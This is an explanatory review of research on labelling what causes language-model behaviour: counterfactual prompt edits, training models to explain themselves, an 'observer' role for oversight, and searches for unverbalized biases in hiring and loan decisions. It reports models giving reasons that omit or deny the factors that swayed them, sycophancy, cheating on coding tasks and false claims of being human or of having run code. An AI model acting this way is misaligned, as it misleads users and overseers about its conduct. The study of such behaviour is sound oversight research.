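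The 30% minimum also excludes rare behaviours, however serious they are. A model that sabotaged one task in a hundred would not be investigated unless it did so much more often on a particular prompt. Behaviours just above the minimum are hard to label. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of responses, removing its cause can lower the rate by at most 40 percentage points, which is too small a change for a claim to be labelled true. Only an edit that makes the behaviour much more common can produce a true claim. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some investigations unusable, and they would like to cover rarer behaviours by sampling more responses.

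Moderate influences are often left out as well. In the earlier travel example, the guide raised the chance that the model recommended Lisbon from 30% to 60%. CHIVE would give this effect no label, since a 30-point increase falls between the two thresholds.

Redundant causes are a worse problem because they can produce misleading labels. With a pair like the two birth-year sentences, CHIVE would record a false claim for each. The investigator can discover the pair by removing both sentences, but the filter against edits that change several things may discard that experiment. Whether it does depends on what the filtering model counts as one change. One claim, for example, was based on renaming both parameters of randomNum.

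### Guessing the cause

A factor that the investigator never thinks of gets no label. In the randomNum prompt, max comes before min, an unusual order that might have contributed to the error. The investigator's report lists no experiment that swaps them, so the order's effect is unknown.

Karvonen and colleagues think that such gaps are uncommon. They expect that a frontier model can nearly always produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, so choosing between hypotheses matters more than inventing them. Their evidence comes from four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to find the cause of a strange behaviour:

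- A model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.
- A model ignored a calculator's wrong output because it had already worked out the answer itself.
- A model completed a rhyming couplet by planning the final word before it began the second line.
- A model kept giving a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted because it had memorized the problem with an incorrect answer.

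The researchers described these behaviours without giving the causes and asked two older models for their five best hypotheses, ten times each. Both models had finished training before the cases were published. Another model judged which hypothesis, if any, matched the published cause.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
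| Answering in Russian | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

These results are good, but they are weak evidence for CHIVE's coverage. Researchers had already explained all four cases, so this small sample leaves out behaviours that nobody could explain. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes and may have included helpful details. The causes lay in the models' training data or internal computation, whereas CHIVE has to find the responsible feature in a prompt that may be thousands of characters long.

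CHIVE is also limited by the number of experiments it runs. An investigator that stops after 15 edits will probably miss the correct hypothesis if it is the fiftieth guess. But the investigator did discover that list position affected the choice of *Phineas and Ferb*, a cause that *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the project, calls far from obvious. The authors' view is plausible for the fairly simple behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues say make up most of their data, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories.

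### Factors without a clean edit

CHIVE edits text and samples the next response, so it does not follow a task through many steps. It cuts each PETRI conversation at every turn and treats the pieces as separate prompts. An experiment on a longer task would also have to restore the files, tools and other conditions as they were at the moment of the edit.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that restoring a saved state can easily fail to reproduce the original run. They saved 24 intermediate states of simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and let a fixed program continue. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and with a 20% failure rate, 20 did. The saved states were identical, but they left out the position of the random-number generator. Restoring that position too removed all the differences. The tasks' final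 scores never changed, so a label based on success might not have been affected, but a label based on the model's next action could have been wrong.

Some influences, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, are not written in the prompt. According to the forum commentary, one could in principle make the test more realistic and measure whether harmful behaviour becomes more common. In practice, it is very hard to write a realistic scenario in which a model has the chance to cause serious harm, such as killing someone. CHIVE can confirm a cause only if it is a feature of the prompt that somebody can edit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using the screening step to look for signs that a model recognizes a test. That could find more responses worth investigating, but the investigator would still need an edit that removes the suspicion without changing the rest of the situation.

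## What models learn from labels found in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's investigations for two kinds of training. In *counterfactual prediction*, the model reads one of its own conversations and predicts, yes or no, whether a particular edit to the prompt would change how often a behaviour occurs. The label is the measured outcome of the edit. In *open-ended explanation*, the model reads the same conversation and explains why it behaved as it did. The label is the investigator's whole report, which is less reliable than a measured outcome.

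The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had run on itself. Qwen3-8B might improve just by learning what Opus, a far stronger model, had found, whereas Qwen3.5-397B had no stronger investigator to learn from.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The training did not target planted hints, so the researchers used hints to test whether the skill transferred. One test took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and added the user's verdict. This measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The other test added cues such as a professor's opinion to MMLU questions. The researchers used the same thresholds as for CHIVE's claims to decide whether a hint had influenced the model's answer. The answer matched the hint in every test case, so a model couldn't succeed by checking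 for a match, although that rule did very well on CREDIT's wrong suggestions.

The table shows how often each predictor said that removing the hint would change the answer.

| Model explained | Predictor | Sycophancy, influential | Sycophancy, non-influential | MMLU, influential | MMLU, non-influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
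| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The two models made opposite errors. Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time before training, and afterwards it still answered yes for 53% of the MMLU hints that had made no difference. Qwen3.5-397B almost never gave a false positive, but even after training it missed 89% of the influential hints on sycophancy. In balanced accuracy, the small model scored higher than Opus on sycophancy (about 0.87 to 0.78) but much lower on MMLU (0.65 to 0.83). The large model scored lower than Opus on both sycophancy (about 0.56 to 0.65) and MMLU (0.72 to 0.80).

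Part of the large model's problem is its cut-off between yes and no. Karvonen and colleagues point out that its AUROC is better than its accuracy suggests. AUROC is the probability that a random true case gets a higher score than a random false one. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, and guessing gives 0.50. A developer could lower the cut-off to catch more influential hints, but choosing a good one requires labelled cases of the new kind, which are scarce when nobody has planted the factor.

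The MMLU test also favours Opus. The hints recommended random options, including the correct one, so answers that didn't depend on the hint were more often correct. A strong model can recognize a correct answer, which helps it judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

The researchers then tested both models on claims from investigations held out of training, some from WildChat and others from PETRI, which had supplied no training prompts. Neither trained model fell more than 0.03 AUROC behind Opus on any set. On the unfiltered WildChat claims, the small model led Opus by 0.015 and the large one by 0.033. Most of this lead came from claims about vague mechanisms, such as a preference for a certain character name. On these, the small model scored 0.848 and Opus 0.822. The models had probably learned some of their own habits, which are hard to infer from a single conversation.

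Matching Opus is a modest achievement, since Opus had received no training on these models, whereas the models themselves had learned from tens of thousands of examples. Every test also used the same claim template as the training. Even so, the skill transferred much further than in Cheah and colleagues' experiments, where training on random words hardly helped with opinions. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that prediction is of little use by itself, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and count the results.

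### Explaining the behaviour freely

In an open-ended explanation, a model could name a cause that nobody had thought of. To test this ability on the same hints, the researchers asked each model why it had given its answer, and a judge checked whether the model attributed the answer to the hint. The table shows how often each model did.

| Model explained | Explainer | Sycophancy, influential | Sycophancy, non-influential | MMLU, influential | MMLU, non-influential |
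|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Qwen3-8B learned to blame the hint without learning to recognize when the hint had influenced an answer. After training, it made fewer omissions but more false attributions, and its balanced accuracy stayed near 0.50. The version trained on yes/no questions had told the sycophancy cases apart quite well, so the conversations contained usable evidence.

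The untrained small model's answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked whether removing the hint would change its answer, it said yes almost every time, but when asked why it gave the answer, it almost never mentioned the hint. Neither pattern shows that the model could tell when the hint mattered.

Qwen3.5-397B's balanced accuracy across the two tests rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus's 0.64. Most of the gain came from the sycophancy test, where Qwen rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Opus named the user's opinion as the cause every time on that test. On MMLU, Qwen's omissions fell from 62% to 30%, but its false attributions rose from 3% to 29%, so its balanced accuracy barely changed.

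Karvonen and colleagues measured counterfactual simulatability on the held-out investigations by having five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predict the outcomes of edits with and without the model's explanation. Explanations from untrained models didn't help. Explanations from trained models helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about edits, and those claims were often wrong.

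The report format may encourage such claims, but it is probably not the main problem. The training reports include measured error rates, whereas a trained model writes its report without running any experiments, so it has to guess the rates. However, training models to write a short paragraph about the cause instead made no consistent difference.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that both tests may understate what the models learned. CHIVE's conversations are long and contain several possible causes, while a hint prompt is short and has one obvious cue. Strong simulators also predict well from the conversation alone, so an explanation can improve their predictions less. On investigations with one clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, every trained model mentioned the trigger more often than before training. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced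 both the training reports and the test.

### Labels that describe an earlier model

CHIVE measures a model before training, so its labels, like those of Cheah and colleagues, can go out of date as training changes the model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this problem had held Qwen3-8B back. They repeated the prediction training with a penalty on changes in the model's ordinary responses. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

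KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(w) log [p₀(w) / p(w)]

where p₀(w) and p(w) are the probabilities that the original and the trained model assign to *w* as the next word piece. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. The researchers applied the penalty to only 1% of the training samples, but this kept the divergence on held-out conversations down to 0.03, about as much as compressing the model's weights to four bits would cause.

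The model's predictions did not improve, so stale labels were probably not limiting them. The penalty may still be useful because it would let a developer add this training at the end of development without altering the model's other behaviour. It also preserved the model's ability to reason before answering, which the ordinary training had damaged.

### Introspective coupling

Guo and colleagues found that a model can learn to describe its current behaviour even when all its labels describe its earlier behaviour. They call this *introspective coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its response would change without a cue. The cue was a suggested answer to an MMLU question, an instruction that framed a Reddit story in the first or third person, or a role assigned to a user whose request the model might refuse. The training minimized

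loss = −log p(explanation | question) + λ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where the explanation is the fixed label and λ sets the strength of the penalty on behavioural change.

Even with the penalty, the model's behaviour changed somewhat. On held-out MMLU questions, it gave the same answers as the original model, both with and without the hint, about 80% of the time. Its explanations matched its own new behaviour in about 88% of cases and the original model's behaviour in 78.5%. When the two behaviours called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour in 79% of the MMLU cases, 82% of the Reddit cases and 63% of the refusal cases. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

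To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on labels from the changed model. The copy predicted the changed model's behaviour with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 88% for the changed model itself.

Guo and colleagues suspect that when the model reports on an answer, it reuses the computation that produced the answer. They copied internal activations from one prompt to another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and at 0.53 in the one trained without it.

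They also tested how accurate the labels have to be. At every training step, they made new labels, with a chosen share matching the model's current behaviour and the rest wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched, and the explanations became much less accurate at 60% or below. This tolerance is encouraging, but errors in real labels are often systematic, and a model can learn those more easily than random ones.

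The 70% threshold fits poorly with another of their results. They trained Qwen on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's own labels on only 53% of examples, and used the penalty to keep Qwen's behaviour close to the original. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, though the explanations' accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues attribute coupling to agreement between the labels and the current behaviour, but agreement here was well below the threshold. They also mention counter-evidence from varying the learning rate, and describe their account as incomplete.

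The model's explanations also matched behaviour that the labels didn't cover. The researchers added nonsense questions with arbitrary answers to the training, without explanations. The model learned the answers and explained with 90.5% accuracy how they would change without the hint, while a model that had not seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance. Explanations also tracked changes in behaviour caused by training on ordinary chats or on empathetic replies that increase sycophancy.

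If this holds more widely, developers won't need to regenerate labels every time they change a model. But each of these models learned to explain only one known type of cue. Guo and colleagues leave open whether coupling would appear with broader training, and CHIVE's edits are far more varied than theirs.

### The observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a paper from the research lab Transluce, adds an *observer* role to Qwen3.6-27B alongside the usual system, user and assistant roles. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person. It uses the same weights as the assistant and reads the same conversation, but its answers stay out of the assistant's context. This separation lets the researchers reward the observer for accuracy alone, whereas developers also train assistants to please users.

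The researchers began with supervised training on an equal mix of two kinds of question. For one kind, the observer saw only a user's prompt and had to predict something about the assistant's response. For the other, the researchers told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, and the observer answered questions about the response without seeing that instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the questions and answers. The researchers also kept training the assistant to imitate its original responses, to limit changes in its behaviour.

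Reinforcement learning followed, and CHIVE's questions entered only at this stage, alongside multiple-choice questions about the assistant's future responses. For a CHIVE question, the observer reasons about a proposed edit and then states the probability *p* that the assistant will show the behaviour afterwards. The reward uses the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

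If *k* of ten responses to the edited prompt show the behaviour, the target is *y* = (*k* + ½)/11. This keeps *y* slightly away from 0 and 1, because ten responses are too few to show that the behaviour never or always happens.

In one example, a user asked the assistant to respond to a short Spanish message in the appropriate language and reminded it that it could search the internet. The assistant treated the message as a greeting in three of ten responses. After the investigator removed the reminder, the assistant did so in two of ten, so y = 2.5/11 ≈ 0.227. A prediction of 30% scores 1 − (0.30 − 0.227)² ≈ 0.995, while a prediction of 90% scores about 0.55.

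The squared error also rewards an observer for expressing uncertainty. Suppose it cannot tell whether an edit will eliminate a behaviour (y ≈ 0.045) or make it universal (y ≈ 0.955). Answering 50% scores 0.79 either way. Predicting one of the two outcomes scores 1 if right and 0.17 if wrong, an average of about 0.59.

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training. The table shows each method's mean AUROC when it answered without reasoning first.

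| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Similar training in the assistant role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger outside model, reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to interpret internal activations | 0.796 |
| Untrained assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
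| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Two of the tests directly concern influence. In the sycophancy test, the observer had to say whether the assistant's verdict on a Reddit story would have been different if the user had not given an opinion, and it scored 0.863. In the other, the observer had to predict whether numerical estimates, such as the total number of black spots on all living giraffes, would shift if the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a bad cause whenever the estimate was above a threshold. It scored 0.890. The remaining tests covered wrong answers given under harmful framing, cheating on coding tasks, and false claims of being human or having run code. The cheating test had only 40 cases, so its score of 0.985 is imprecise.

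### How much the counterfactual questions contributed

CHIVE's questions seem to have added little to the best score. Supervised training alone, without them, reached 0.904 or 0.907 (the paper gives both figures). Of the two kinds of supervised question, training on only predictions gave 0.878 and training on only hidden traits gave 0.890.

When the observer reasoned before answering, reinforcement learning raised its mean AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823, and its reasoning grew from about 600 to 1,700 tokens. But this training combined CHIVE's questions with the multiple-choice ones, and the reported ablations vary only the supervised data, so the improvement could have come from either kind of question. The version in the assistant role used only CHIVE's questions for reinforcement learning, but there is no matching score from before that stage to compare with its 0.877. Even after the improvement,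 the observer with reasoning only matches GLM-5.3's 0.822 and scores well below what it achieves without reasoning. The researchers suspect that a stated percentage is a coarser measure than the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

The observer's labels also went out of date. When the researchers drew new responses to 120 of the supervised prompts after training, only 70% of the prediction labels and 34% of the hidden-trait labels still fitted. The second figure probably exaggerates the change, because a hidden-trait label describes one response, and a new response from the original assistant might not have fitted it either. About 15% of these labels were faulty from the start because they quoted a different response to the same prompt.

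The outdated labels did little harm to the observer, which scored 0.899 on the changed assistant's conversations. The changed assistant also got much better at answering questions about itself, improving from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers cannot tell whether it had learned to report on itself or had started to behave in ways that were easier to detect. Easier detection is less likely to be the main explanation, because an outside reader's score rose only from 0.828 to 0.848.

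### Whether a model knows its own causes better than an outsider

A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has *privileged access*, meaning information about its internal state that an outsider lacks. Or it might have learned its habits from the training data, as any other model could. To tell which, researchers train the model and a second model on the same data about the first and compare their predictions, but results so far conflict.

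| | Karvonen and colleagues | Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explained | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | The same two models, in the hint test | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Outsider | The other model of the pair | The other model of the pair | Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super |
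| Question | Would this edit change how often the behaviour occurs? | Would removing the hint change the answer, and to what? | Did the assistant misbehave, or would its answer change? |
| Finding | No advantage for the model itself | An advantage for the model itself | A large advantage for the model itself |

Karvonen and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They trained both models on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. Neither Qwen nor Llama predicted itself better than the outside model did. All four trained models came close to or matched Opus, which had only read the conversations. This suggests they all relied on evidence visible in the text.

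Li and colleagues found the opposite with the same pair of models on planted hints. They report similar advantages when models describe their own internal features and the effects of changing their activations. Close relatives of a model described its features about as well as the model itself did, so for features, at least, the advantage seems to come from similar internals and doesn't require a model to be explaining itself.

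The difference in the questions may explain the conflict. A multiple-choice question with a hint still contains the plain question, so a model might work out its unhinted answer internally and report it. In CHIVE, the model sees only a description of an edit and must predict how that edit would change the frequency of some behaviour across many long responses, which is much harder to work out internally. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that *Looking Inward* (2024), which introduced the test, found no advantage on hints either, with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that with CHIVE's varied questions a model needs more data to learn its general habits before any private information can help.

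Transluce's comparison shows the largest gap but is hard to interpret, because the trained outsiders did badly. Both scored well below GLM-5.3, which had no training on the assistant. On false claims of being human or having run code, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995, while the outsiders scored between 0.52 and 0.63 at the learning rates the researchers tried. A model can spot a claim to be human by reading carefully, without access to Qwen's weights. Inkling-Small also put too little probability on the permitted answers in part of the test about bets, which suggests it had trouble with the format. The gap may therefore reflect a failure to train the outsiders properly.

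Another of Transluce's tests gives better evidence of a self-advantage. It used multiple-choice questions about responses the assistant had not yet written, such as how it would begin a joke. The untrained assistant answered 58% correctly, compared with 48% for GLM-5.3. A model can presumably answer such questions by starting to compose the response internally. That gives it an advantage in predicting what it will write, but not necessarily in knowing which part of a prompt caused it.

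The dispute affects which model should be trained on the labels. If a model has no special knowledge of what causes its behavior, a developer could train an outside model to predict those causes and leave the original unchanged, which would also keep the original's labels from becoming outdated. A fairer test of the outside model would be to use a strong one, such as GLM-5.3, and train it on the same data.

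## Searching for unstated biases across a whole set of decisions

CHIVE resamples one conversation at a time and investigates behaviour that looks unexpected. If an applicant's name changed only three loan decisions in a hundred, CHIVE would almost certainly miss the effect, because no single approval or rejection would look odd. An influence this small shows up only across many decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline for finding such influences. It searches for "unverbalized biases", which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its chain of thought does not cite as reasons. The paper uses "bias" descriptively, so the term can include factors that a fair decision-maker might also consider.

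### Proposing concepts and editing applications

The pipeline needs a set of similar cases, each with a yes-or-no decision. The researchers used 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For each task, a program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each group. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and proposes concepts that might sway a biased decision-maker, such as gender, tone or knowledge of Spanish. Its input excludes the target model's decisions, so it cannot choose concepts to fit the results.

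For each concept, o3 also writes one instruction for strengthening it and one for weakening it. GPT-4.1-mini follows these instructions to produce two versions of each application. In a test of gender, Christopher Taylor became Christina Taylor and the pronouns changed to match. In a test of Spanish, one version of a résumé claimed fluency and the other did not mention the language.

Before testing a concept, the pipeline checks the target model's reasoning on unedited applications. If more than 30% of the responses cite the concept as a reason, the pipeline drops the concept because the model already discloses it.

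### Testing many concepts at once

The target model makes one decision on each version. Between 80% and 95% of pairs receive the same decision twice. McNemar's test uses only the others, known as discordant pairs. Let *b* be the number of applications that the model accepts only when the concept is strengthened, and *c* the number that it accepts only when the concept is weakened. If the concept has no systematic effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so *b* and *c* should be about equal. For *n* applications, the effect size and an approximate test statistic are

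Δ = (b − c) / n

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, and the model accepts 400 when the concept is weakened and 430 when it is strengthened. The effect size is 3 percentage points. If 30 applicants gained a place and nobody lost one, z is 5.5, which would almost never happen by chance. If 65 gained a place and 35 lost one, z is 3.0, and a difference at least this large would happen by chance about three times in 1,000.

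Three in 1,000 is not strong enough evidence when the pipeline tests so many concepts. With the usual threshold of 0.05, testing 100 concepts that have no effect would give about five false findings. The researchers therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of concepts tested. For 100 concepts, the threshold becomes 0.0005, which limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. This limit applies separately to each of the study's 21 combinations of model and task, so about one of them could still contain a false finding.

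To save model calls, the pipeline starts with 200 applications and roughly doubles the number at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false finding, so the pipeline uses the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which demands much stronger evidence early on:

threshold = 2 [1 − Φ(z* / √t)]

Here *t* is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z* is the value of z needed at the end. With 100 concepts, the threshold is about 0.0000009 at the halfway point and 0.0005 at the end. Once a concept has at least 25 discordant pairs, the pipeline also simulates the remaining data and drops the concept if its chance of reaching significance is below 1%.

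At each stage, GPT-5-mini also reads the reasoning behind both decisions in every discordant pair. A concept counts as unverbalized if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of these pairs. On 100 sampled responses, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human annotators 84% of the time.

This check is too coarse to label acknowledgment in a single response. A concept can pass as unverbalized even if the model disclosed it in a quarter of the flipped decisions. The paper's definition also counts dismissing a concept as citing it. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes described an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did change the decision, that statement is false, but the concept still counts as disclosed. Elsewhere in the paper, Arcuschin and colleagues describe such cases as filter errors.

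### What the pipeline found

The researchers tested seven models, all released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). They report 52 biases with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. The table gives one example of each main kind, and its last column shows how often the reasoning cited the concept when the decision flipped.

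| Task | Favoured version | Model | Effect in points | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Woman | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Hiring | Fluent in Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans | Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |

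Earlier researchers had found gender and race effects in hiring by testing for them directly. The pipeline found them again without anyone specifying them in advance. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names or other details associated with Black Americans. Every gender effect in the study favoured women, and every race effect favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they did not test this.

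The effects of Spanish, English proficiency and formal tone were new. The number 52 overstates the variety, though, because the pipeline often tested the same idea in several ways. For example, six of the concepts in the hiring results are versions of gender.

The paper's confidence intervals make the findings look weaker than they are. Seventeen of the 52 intervals include zero, even though every finding passed a much stricter test than a 95% interval implies. The intervals are too wide because the researchers calculated them with the Agresti–Caffo method, which ignores the pairing and treats the two versions as if they came from separate groups of applicants.

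Some of the largest effects are missing from the list because the models' reasoning usually cited the factors behind them. In hiring, for example, a local address raised acceptances by 20 points and good English raised them by 21.5 points.

The researchers also tested whether the Spanish effect reflected a preference for multilingual applicants. They compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin on 200 résumés in each of four models. Spanish raised acceptances by 3.5 to 5 points, while French changed them by between −0.5 and 2 points. The researchers think this suggests an ethnic or cultural association. However, none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The four models also did not include QwQ-32B, the only one in which the pipeline had found an unverbalized Spanish bias.

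As a check, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was told to state. But the prompts told the model to "always" approve one group and reject the other, so this result is little evidence of how many 3-point effects the pipeline misses.

Reasoning models' advantage in acknowledging planted cues may not carry over to unplanted factors. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged planted cues in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base. On loans, each model had three unverbalized biases and disclosed about 97% of the concepts that affected its decisions. This is weak evidence that the advantage disappears, because many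 loan concepts are financial details, such as income, that almost any model would discuss.

### Edits that change more than the concept

All these results depend on edits that change one concept and leave the rest of the application alone, but some edits changed more than that. To make a résumé longer, GPT-4.1-mini added new responsibilities and achievements. To make a school less prestigious, it replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year degree from a community college. GPT-5.2 rated up to 100 pairs for each concept, and the pipeline kept a concept only if at least 75% of its pairs isolated the concept well. This removed 42% of the concepts, including résumé length and school prestige.

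Some flawed edits probably got through. In the paper's example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants "my family and me to recharge". The formal version also adds a family, which might matter to a loan officer.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a partial remedy. They study reward models, which score responses during a language model's training, and want to measure how much an attribute of a response changes its score. A language model asked to change one attribute often tidies the text too. If *y* is a text with the attribute, R is its score, and Re(y, w) rewrites it with the attribute present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0), the obvious estimate is

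R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

This compares an untidied original with a tidied rewrite. RATE rewrites the text a second time to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewrites:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o then restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

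The correction works on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute. Fixing typos meets the first assumption if the rewriter does it every time. Adding a family whenever the tone becomes formal violates it, and a second rewrite would add the family again. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline should already get some of RATE's benefit, because GPT-4.1-mini writes both versions and is likely to tidy both.

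Even a clean edit can change a decision for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to 14.9% of 919 medical questions, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing every edit with paraphrases that alter a similar share of the text. McNemar's test partly protects the hiring and loan results from this problem. Flips caused by general sensitivity to wording should go both ways about equally often and cancel out in *b* − *c*, but a flip in a single applicant's case could still be due to wording.

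### Why an average effect does not label one decision

In the example with 1,000 applicants, acceptances rose from 400 to 430. These totals show only the net change of 30. Anywhere from 30 to 830 applicants could have received a different decision. The maximum of 830 would occur if all 400 applicants who were originally accepted were rejected and 430 others were accepted.

The pipeline narrows this range by recording each pair of decisions, but it draws only one response for each version. The models sample their words, so the two decisions in a pair can differ by chance. Suppose that 65 applicants gained a place, 35 lost one, and the concept never hurts anybody. Then all 35 losses are due to chance, and chance probably produced about 35 of the gains as well. The concept caused the other 30 or so gains, but nothing in the data identifies which ones. A program that labelled all 65 gains as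 influenced would therefore be wrong about roughly 35 of them.

The concept may instead have raised every applicant's chance of acceptance by three points without deciding any individual case. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-32B judged whether biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But changing gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model usually favored one answer strongly. If any change in probability counts as influence, gender influenced most of these answers, even though changing it would have flipped few of them.

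To label the decision on one applicant, a researcher would have to sample many responses to both the original application and an edited version, as CHIVE does for single conversations. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline leaves the original out of the comparison. In one test of names, it turned Geoffrey Sullivan's résumé into one for Keisha Sullivan and another for Emily Sullivan. A difference between the decisions on those two résumés does not show whether Geoffrey's name affected the decision on his.

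The researcher would also need to resample several paraphrases of the original. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed a set of medical decisions, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between repeated responses to the same prompt. Twelve of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the effect of paraphrasing. Without paraphrases, the researcher could therefore label a case as influenced by gender when any rewording would have had the same effect.

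### Effects for each question

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) came closer to labelling single cases. They used GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and write versions of it that each remove or replace one concept. They then drew 50 responses to every version and calculated two numbers for each concept. The *causal effect* is the average KL divergence between the model's answers to the edited and original questions. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across its concepts.

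One question described a low-income man asking for help with measurements and a rich man checking an oven, then asked who was generally incompetent. The models almost always answered that this could not be determined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 effect | GPT-3.5 mentions | GPT-4o effect | GPT-4o mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
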